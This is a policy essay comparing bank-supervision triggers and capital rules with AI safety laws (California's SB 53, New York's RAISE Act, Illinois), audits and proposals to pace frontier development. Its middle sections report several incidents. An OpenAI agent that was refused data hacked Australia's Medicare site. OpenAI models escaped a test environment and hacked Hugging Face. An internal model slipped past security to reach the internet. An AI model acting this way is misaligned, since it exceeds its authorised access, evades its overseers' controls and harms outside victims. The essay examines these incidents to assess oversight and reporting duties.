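According to the broadcaster KQED, the Fed's review found that the looser rules introduced in 2019 and less assertive supervision had let the bank's problems fester. Under the old $50 billion threshold, stricter duties would have applied before the bank's fastest growth. The review also estimated that, under the earlier liquidity rules, the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022. That shortfall would have given supervisors a clear reason to intervene three months before the run.

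American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* disputes this emphasis. The think tank accepts that the bank's managers and supervisors failed. The Fed considers the 2018 reform the third main cause, but the think tank blames inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises instead.

The review partly supports the critics. regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes its concession that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", although they would probably have made the bank more resilient. An earlier stress test might not have helped either, because the Fed's 2022 test assumed very low interest rates and the bank's losses came from rising rates.

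The claim about supervisory style is harder to test. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog calls the conclusions on this the review's most interesting but also its "most nebulous". Michael Barr, who led the review, was also judging the policy of his predecessor, who oversaw the 2019 changes.

The higher threshold helps explain why the bank had lighter duties and why some took effect late, but not why supervisors failed to get known problems fixed. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. A lower threshold would have given supervisors more information and the bank more protection, but supervisors would still have had to use their powers.

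### Capital as a late signal

Another trigger depends on a bank's capital, whatever the bank's size. Capital is the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts, so it absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government fund that insures them. After hundreds of savings institutions failed in the 1980s, Congress decided that regulators had acted too slowly. A 1991 law introduced prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls.

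The table shows the main capital ratio, which compares capital with assets weighted by their risk. Regulators check other ratios too.

| Category | Capital ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | 6% to 8% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth |
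| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Stronger measures, such as replacing managers or selling shares |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity at or below 2% of total assets | Usually closure within 90 days |

For years, the system seemed to work. The number of undercapitalised banks fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, and none failed between June 2004 and January 2007. But GAO noted in 2007 that a strong economy was partly responsible, and warned that capital was a lagging indicator.

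The financial crisis was the first serious test of prompt corrective action. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted more than 300 bank failures since 2007, which cost the insurance fund almost $60 billion. In 2010 alone, 157 banks with combined assets of about $93 billion failed, at an estimated cost of $24 billion, or roughly 26 cents per dollar of assets. Every bank that went through prompt corrective action and then failed caused the fund a loss. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had not gone through it.

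Regulators replied that the process encouraged banks to raise capital and helped regulators close failing banks in an orderly way. A comparison of failed banks shows that the trigger often came too late to serve one of its main purposes, preventing losses. But the comparison can't show that prompt corrective action was useless, since it leaves out any banks that recovered because of the trigger.

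A hypothetical example shows why capital lags behind a bank's condition. A bank has $100 million in ordinary loans, $90 million in deposits and $10 million in capital, for a capital ratio of 10 percent. Borrowers who owe $9 million then get into difficulty. The bank remains well capitalised until it records the losses. Once it writes off the full $9 million, it has $1 million of capital against $91 million of loans, a ratio of about 1.1 percent, and it falls from the best capital category to the worst in one step.

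Real banks usually declined only a little more slowly. National Mortgage News' *Why Capital Is a Poor Predictor of Bank Failures* examined 322 banks that failed from 2008 to 2010. In the quarter before regulators seized them, 91 percent were undercapitalised or worse. The time from well capitalised to failure averaged 403 days and was most commonly nine months. Low capital was therefore a reliable sign that a bank was about to fail, but it left little time to save the bank.

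Silicon Valley Bank never set off this trigger. It had paper losses of about $15 billion, almost as much as its shareholders' equity, on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. The rules let it leave those losses out of its capital ratio, so it was officially well capitalised until the run.

GAO found that other measures gave earlier warning. It built a statistical model to predict bank failures one to two years ahead, and tested measures such as bad loans, liquidity and how heavily a bank lent to one sector. Bad loans and liquidity were important predictors, and they were better at identifying the failed banks that prompt corrective action had missed.

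GAO also surveyed 29 experts from regulators, industry and research, and 23 wanted to change the system. The most popular option was adjusting the capital categories for each bank's risk profile, followed by raising capital ratios and adding another trigger, such as asset quality. The experts cautioned that the effects of any of these changes would depend on the details. Another trigger could catch problems earlier but might be hard to implement, because a bank can have many risky loans and still be sound.

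Counting AI incidents could mislead regulators in a similar way. Serious incidents are better evidence of danger than a doubtful test score, but a regulator that waits for them may have little time left to prevent worse ones.

### Risky firms or risky activities

Insurers, investment funds and other companies that aren't banks can also endanger the financial system. Congress let regulators judge which of these companies need supervision instead of setting a fixed threshold. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, can place such a company under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. This step, called designation, requires a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. The Council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014, but none was still designated by the end of 2018.

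The alternative is to regulate a risky activity wherever it takes place. In 2019, the Council adopted guidance that put this approach first, reasoning that it would address risks across the whole system, avoid putting designated companies at a disadvantage, and use existing regulators' expertise. In the March 2020 crisis, investors pulled money out of many money market funds at once, and the Fed had to step in. This illustrated the case for regulating activities, since designating one fund would have done little about a danger spread across all of them.

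However, an activity-based rule works only if some regulator has authority over the activity and is willing to use it. A company can also be dangerous because of how it combines several activities, each of which looks manageable to the agency that oversees it. In 2023, the Council stopped putting activities first, saying this would help it respond to threats from any source.

In March 2026, the Council voted unanimously to propose a return to the 2019 approach, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that business groups had asked the Treasury to repeal the 2023 guidance. Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026), the Council would consider designating a company only if activity-based regulation could not, or did not, deal with the risk. A threat would have to be able to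 inflict "severe damage" on the broader economy. The 2023 guidance required only that it could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for economic activity.

The Council would also have to find that the expected benefits of designation justified the costs, and would assess how likely the company was to become financially distressed. By the cost-to-loss rule, a designation that costs $200 million a year and guards against a $100 billion collapse is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of collapse by more than 0.2 percentage points. The test is reasonable in principle, but nobody can measure a change that small for a single company. The proposal allows for this by letting the Council consider benefits it can't quantify, so the outcome would still depend heavily on judgment.

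The Financial Stability Oversight Council was already not using its power to designate nonbank companies. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of federal inspectors general, found that the Council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Council said this was because it had not selected any company for designation. Other committees were monitoring risks, and the inspectors found no fault with the Council's efforts to fulfil its legal duties. They suggested requiring the committee to meet only when a company was under in-depth review.

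The 2023 guidance was in force for only the last few months of that period, so the audit provides little evidence about whether easier rules would have led to more designations. But years without a designation could mean that no company was dangerous enough or that the Council was reluctant to act, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

The Council had not settled the matter by the autumn. In July, the Treasury Department (2026) reported that the Council was still finalising the guidance. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of the September meeting, mentions votes on the budget and minutes but none on the guidance.

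### Supervision between the triggers

Bank examiners can inspect loans, question managers and order changes while a bank's capital still looks healthy and no threshold has been crossed. In the 2008 crisis, more than 80 percent of the banks that failed had already been on a regulatory watch list, on average for more than a year. Yet GAO found that in many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or fell below the capital threshold.

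In 1991, GAO examined 72 cases and concluded that bank regulators should have been tougher in 37 of them. *Bank Supervision*, GAO testimony from the same period, reported that banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers. GAO therefore proposed a "tripwire system" that would force regulators to act on specific unsafe practices. Congress instead tied the mandatory steps mainly to capital. It also provided for standards on matters such as management and asset quality, but let regulators decide whether to enforce them. Twenty years later, GAO again recommended triggers that would prompt action earlier.

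Examiners and triggers can make up for each other's weaknesses. An examiner can notice a danger that no formula covers, but may hesitate to confront a profitable bank. A mandatory trigger requires action even then, but only if the danger shows up in what it measures. Regulators could combine the two by requiring a modest response to an early warning, such as a written plan within 30 days of a bank joining the watch list, and reserving closure for much stronger evidence. Google DeepMind's early-warning thresholds for AI are similar to a watch list, but the company decides what to do when a model reaches one.

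Two US bank regulators have since narrowed what examiners look for. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that new standards from August direct examiners to focus on material financial risks. That could help them concentrate on dangers like the interest-rate losses at Silicon Valley Bank. But GAO found that problems such as weak management usually appear before capital falls, so examiners who wait until weak management becomes a material financial risk may lose much of the early warning.

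## Oversight that does not wait for a trigger

Several AI laws now impose duties that, like bank supervision, apply to the companies they cover at all times, whether or not anyone has found a dangerous model. The main duties are to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, tell officials about risks from models used inside the company, protect staff who raise concerns, and keep records.

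A standing duty to report avoids one of the main weaknesses of a trigger, which is that an unclear test result can give a company an excuse not to report. A quarterly report is due whether or not the company thinks a model has crossed a threshold. Officials can also compare each report with the last, which may help them notice a danger that grows slowly.

### Who must do what, and when

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) set the pattern for US state laws. It covers any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

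Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new model. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

A large developer must also publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, secures unreleased models, uses outside assessors and handles risks from internal use. It must review the framework every year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. Every three months, it sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It may redact trade secrets from published documents but must keep the unredacted versions for five years.

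SB 53 keeps capability thresholds but lets each company set its own. The state can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework.

New York's law uses the same definitions of a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and it takes effect in January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Large developers will fund a new office in the state's financial regulator, which will receive the reports and can add reporting rules.

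Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as closely mirroring California's. Its main addition is a yearly audit. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated, with California contributing transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audits. The table also uses Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) and a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft.

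| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule | Regularly |
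| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | No section on them | Duties from January 2027 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Largest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's duties cover more models, because the AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. A company can show that it complies by following the code of practice. Under the code's safety chapter, the company sends its framework and a report on each model in scope to the European Commission's AI Office. A first incident report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on these models.

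### Thresholds that decide who reports

California's SB 53 places no obligations on a developer that has never trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the law still depends on training compute, which is a poor guide to danger. But a reporting threshold can be much less precise than a trigger for safeguards, because it only has to cover the companies most likely to have something worth reporting, while the trigger has to separate dangerous models from safe ones.

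Requiring a needless report also costs less than requiring a needless pause. Suppose that reporting costs a company $2 million a year and a needless pause costs $1 billion. A law that wrongly makes ten harmless companies report costs them $20 million a year, a fiftieth of the cost of one needless pause. Lawmakers can therefore set a low reporting threshold and accept that it will cover some companies unnecessarily. The biggest developers are so far above the $500 million threshold that doubling or halving it wouldn't change their duties.

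Failing to cover a dangerous company is a worse mistake than covering a harmless one, since officials may then hear nothing from it. SB 53's revenue test looks back a year, so a company that first earns more than $500 million in 2027 doesn't become a large developer until 2028, although it must report incidents in the meantime. The law also states that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks. By January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this.

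A less obvious threshold lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
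- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's AI safety law gives developers a permanent duty to report safety incidents, but the events that trigger a report are often late signals of danger, like a fall in a bank's capital. Only one kind of reportable incident can occur before serious harm does. If a thief copied a model's weights, the developer wouldn't have to report it until someone was hurt. A critic quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* called such thefts a "huge, huge red flag" that authorities should hear about.

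The definition also fits cumulative harm poorly. Ten hacks that each did $200 million of damage would cost $2 billion, yet none would count as a catastrophe. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary could reveal a trend, but only among incidents serious enough for someone to report.

### Regulating the company

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for entity-based regulation, which attaches duties to a company and its practices instead of to a particular model. Such regulation might cover companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development.

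Such a law could deal with problems that no model test would reveal. A better evaluation of Anthropic's models, for example, wouldn't have revealed that the company had left its bioweapon classifiers off for contractors. A company also stays in scope while it retrains, distils and combines its models, so regulators needn't decide each time whether it has produced a new one. Regulators can also keep track of a few companies more easily than dozens of models.

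SB 53 is only partly entity-based. A company comes under the law by training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it has to report incidents only for models of that size. The law merely encourages reports about smaller ones. If a small OpenAI model escaped its controls and injured someone, OpenAI wouldn't have to tell California. Extending the duty to all of a covered company's models would close this gap without changing the law's entry thresholds.

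The main weakness of entity-based regulation is that danger can arise outside the regulated companies. A small company may build a dangerous model cheaply by imitating a larger model, and once a model is free to download, its developer can no longer control how people use it, however good the developer's practices are. Rules for companies are therefore most useful against dangers inside the leading developers, such as theft, sabotage and automated research, and less useful against capabilities that have already spread.

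### Risk reports, audits and evaluators on site

Anthropic has voluntarily committed to publishing regular risk reports. Unlike the summaries that companies send to California, these reports are public, so outsiders can challenge their reasoning, as METR has done. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and only officials with a specific need to know may read the ones on internal use. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the removal of the summaries from public disclosure among the late changes to SB 53.

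Secrecy is partly justified because a summary of how a model could evade its controls might help an attacker. But it leaves a handful of officials to decide whether a company's account is plausible, and they may need outside experts to help.

From January 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of advanced models and no financial conflict of interest. The audit covers the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted version of the report.

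These audits test companies against "their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). They can catch a company that breaks its promises, but they can't show whether the promises are strong enough. They also give companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one. SB 53's penalty for breaking one's own framework has the same effect. Having to justify each change publicly may discourage a company from openly weakening its framework, though Anthropic did so in February 2026 and published its reasons.

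State standards would remove much of this incentive, and California's November recommendations include them. The state is also building up its supply of auditors. The governor announced that agencies would speed up work on two new laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement too, but it was dropped during months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

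A yearly audit is slow compared with AI development, so evaluators have also begun working inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and likened them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

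An evaluator on site can question staff and see a model long before its release, which reduces the chance that a danger goes unnoticed between tests. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' power. Evaluators are there by agreement and can only advise and publish, while examiners have a legal right to be there and can order a bank to change what it does. Redactions can also hide a lot, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research.

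### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent turned to Services Australia's Medicare site and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information.

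| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the site is vulnerable |
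| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach |

The news took nine days from the email to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "unacceptable" and criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox.

None of the three state laws would have required OpenAI to report the breach. New York's and Illinois's weren't yet in force. California's SB 53 was in force, but nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agent got around the Australian government's security, but nothing in the published account suggests that it deceived OpenAI. OpenAI's next summary to California might have mentioned the breach, but only if the company had included it in an assessment of catastrophic risk.

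California had already reached a similar conclusion about a more serious case. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed used a different definition, which covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including a model acting without a user's request. An agent that responds to a refused request by hacking a government server arguably fits that definition. The final act replaced this wording with California's.

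OpenAI has suggested a definition that fits even better. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. When OpenAI published this request on 21 August, its security team had already recorded the Medicare breach, but the company didn't tell Services Australia for another 20 days.

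The value of a reporting duty depends on where the time went. The breach and the email were 83 days apart, and 54 of those days passed before the date by which OpenAI had recorded the breach. If a deadline had started on 12 August, the report would have arrived this much sooner:

| Deadline | Report due | Days before OpenAI's actual email |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois | 15 August | 26 |
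| Five days, as in the EU code for cybersecurity breaches | 17 August | 24 |
| 15 days, as in California | 27 August | 14 |

Even the strictest of these would have removed less than a third of the delay. The rest came from slow detection, which a reporting deadline can't fix. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing "billions" of past evaluation and training runs. Ax Sharma, a security researcher quoted by Coker, concluded that companies need dedicated monitoring of their agents' actions as they run.

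The report might also have gone to the wrong place. California may pass incident reports to its legislature and governor, the federal government and state agencies, but SB 53 doesn't mention foreign governments or the victim. New York's office may, but need not, share reports with other governmental entities. A report under the EU code would go to Brussels. Services Australia needed to hear directly because only it could fix its server, and until it did, anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it.

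The duties that would have helped most were to monitor agents as they work and to tell the victim promptly. If OpenAI had noticed the breach in June and told a regulator as well as the victim, officials would have known about a month before the Hugging Face hack that the company's agents could break into outside systems. The report might not have prevented that hack, but it would have given officials a reason to ask what OpenAI was doing to contain its agents.

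### Self-reporting

Critics object that these laws depend on companies to report on themselves. The developer usually discovers the incident, decides whether it meets the definition and writes the account. The penalties are also small. California's maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue and a far smaller share for the largest developers. If a company saw a 10 percent chance of being caught, its expected penalty for staying silent would be at most $100,000, apart from the damage to its reputation.

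Voluntary disclosure has a mixed record so far. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack without being required to, and in September it published six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News. Companies may report more than the law requires when an incident is likely to come out anyway or when they want stricter rules for everyone. But companies that disclose voluntarily choose when to do so and whom to tell, as the Medicare case showed.

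A standing duty also makes some failures easy to prove. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. An outside group can notice a missing document without access to the company, but it can rarely show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. It is up to the attorney general and the courts to decide whether the omission broke the law.

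Employees are another check, and SB 53 protects some of them. A large developer must provide an anonymous channel for reporting concerns and give whoever reports one monthly updates on its investigation. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies, and the California Legislature analysis confirms that contractors were removed. An engineer on another team who noticed an agent attacking a foreign website would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.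 That law protects employees who report violations, but some worrying events are not violations.

### Too many reports or too few

A wider definition of an incident would add some useful reports but many more useless ones. If OpenAI had to report one in every million agent runs, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. Most of these could go unread, since investigators open few of the cash reports that US banks file.

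The Medicare email shows that even a single report can be delayed. It arrived in a mailbox for public tips and took more than a week to reach the people responsible for national cybersecurity. Governments could partly fix this by giving developers a contact who is on duty at all hours. The RAISE Act similarly requires each large developer to give New York three named contacts, so that officials can reach it quickly.

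A law could also require more or less detail depending on how serious an event is. Developers might keep a log of minor events that officials could inspect, send monthly totals, and report immediately only when a model has entered someone else's system or escaped its own. The totals would help officials notice harm that builds up over many small incidents without having to read about each one. Defining serious events by unauthorised access is also fairly easy to apply, because staff can check whether it happened without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

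### Information without the power to act

California's Office of Emergency Services can receive a report, review it and pass it on, but SB 53 doesn't let it order a developer to do anything. The attorney general can seek fines for missing, false or misleading documents and for breaches of a company's own framework. A company that follows a weak framework and honestly reports a serious danger has complied with the law.

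Under New York's law, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, not safety, and the fine for failing to file it is $1,000 a day.

The EU has much more power. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. The Commission's weakness is that its evaluation unit is small.

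State officials can sometimes use other laws to follow up on what they learn. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the Hugging Face hack and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details about its models' security and risks. In Australia, Albanese ordered an urgent review and asked for advice on whether any offence had occurred. Both responses came after the harm but were faster than writing a new law.

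The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), published in November, is the fullest defence of the California approach. It argues that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act before they have enough evidence, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for it. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The law lets companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies ways to check their claims.

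*Trust but Verify* answers the objection about power by treating SB 53 as an early stage. It says the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that California still needs stronger evaluation and assessment, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that fully automate AI research. Its answer to the problem of self-reporting is verification, which is still the least developed part of the law. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't require an audit. Three of the report's contributors have since joined organizations on both sides of this arrangement, one going to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to the California office that receives the incident reports.

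The events of 2026 make a stronger case for gathering evidence than for relying on SB 53 to gather it. News that AI agents had hacked outside systems quickly led to investigations, an executive order and California's November proposal for shutdown powers. But the most influential evidence came from OpenAI's disclosure of a hack that SB 53 didn't cover. For SB 53 to inform later laws, developers will have to report incidents like the Medicare breach while the damage is still small.

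## Limiting the pace of development instead of its level

Under a duty to report, officials learn what a company is doing, but the company can still develop models as fast as it likes. A government or a company can also limit the pace of development, even if nobody knows which step will be dangerous. Testing, safeguards and public institutions then have more time to keep up.

Limiting the pace of AI development is known as pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published for the AI forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, defines it as moderating when AI systems above a stated capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) compares it to "flattening the curve". Pacing keeps development going at a chosen speed, whereas a pause halts it and restarts it later, perhaps in a worse position. But Leicht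 complained in November 2026 that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice.

### Why speed matters at every level

Limiting the pace of development is attractive because, under the lead-time formula, slower growth raises the highest safe trigger. In the starting example, with danger at 100, growth of 4 points a month and six months before safeguards were ready, the highest safe trigger was 66. If growth fell to 2 points a month, scores would rise by 12 points over the six months instead of 24, and the highest safe trigger would be 78.

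The developer could also leave the trigger at 66. At 4 points a month, that trigger is low enough only if danger begins at 100 or above, but at 2 points a month it is low enough if danger begins at 88 or above. Halving the speed therefore makes up for overestimating the point where danger begins by up to 12 points, even if nobody notices the mistake.

Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that slower growth gives safety research more time before each capability arrives but also exposes people to the risks of each level for longer. At the steady hazard of 2 percent a year used earlier, spending two years at a level instead of one year raises the chance of a catastrophe there from about 2 percent to about 4 percent. Slowing down is worthwhile only if people use the extra time to reduce the danger.

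Gan's economic model suggests that how a company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers matters a great deal. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts it to 51 percent. The best rule that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. However, the model limits how long any capability can be delayed, so it can't show what a longer slowdown would achieve.

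### The employees' letter and Amodei's essays

The idea gained wide attention in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. According to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic endorsed the letter and Amodei signed it.

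Amodei (2026) went further in September, calling for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

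Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers, but that researchers can learn more from current models. He believes that spending even "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits on the pace of development among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

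In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The most novel element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models, though it could keep using older ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human intervention or understanding. Companies have used AI for years for routine parts of research, such as writing code to filter data, so a ban on all AI assistance would cover a lot of harmless work. A waiting period avoids the need to sort research tasks into safe and dangerous ones.

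### What Anthropic slowed down

Anthropic also voluntarily delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He did not cite an incident or a crossed threshold as the reason. He may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

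For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also not use it for research to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that safety and security staff can still use the model during the wait. The company is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens it had already moved. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic can end them when it likes.

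Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September because an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic instead acted on a weakness in its own preparations, which a company can find without proving that any model is dangerous.

### How much time the measures buy

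In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The AI Futures Project produced this figure, and its estimates of the effect of waiting periods, with its model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. It reports medians because the range of possible outcomes is wide.

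The effect is so small because Anthropic stopped one training run but not its research. Staff can keep testing new methods with the models they already have, so the run that starts in January can use whatever they learn. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
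| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| | About 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |

The last two rows assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. During the wait, research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for.

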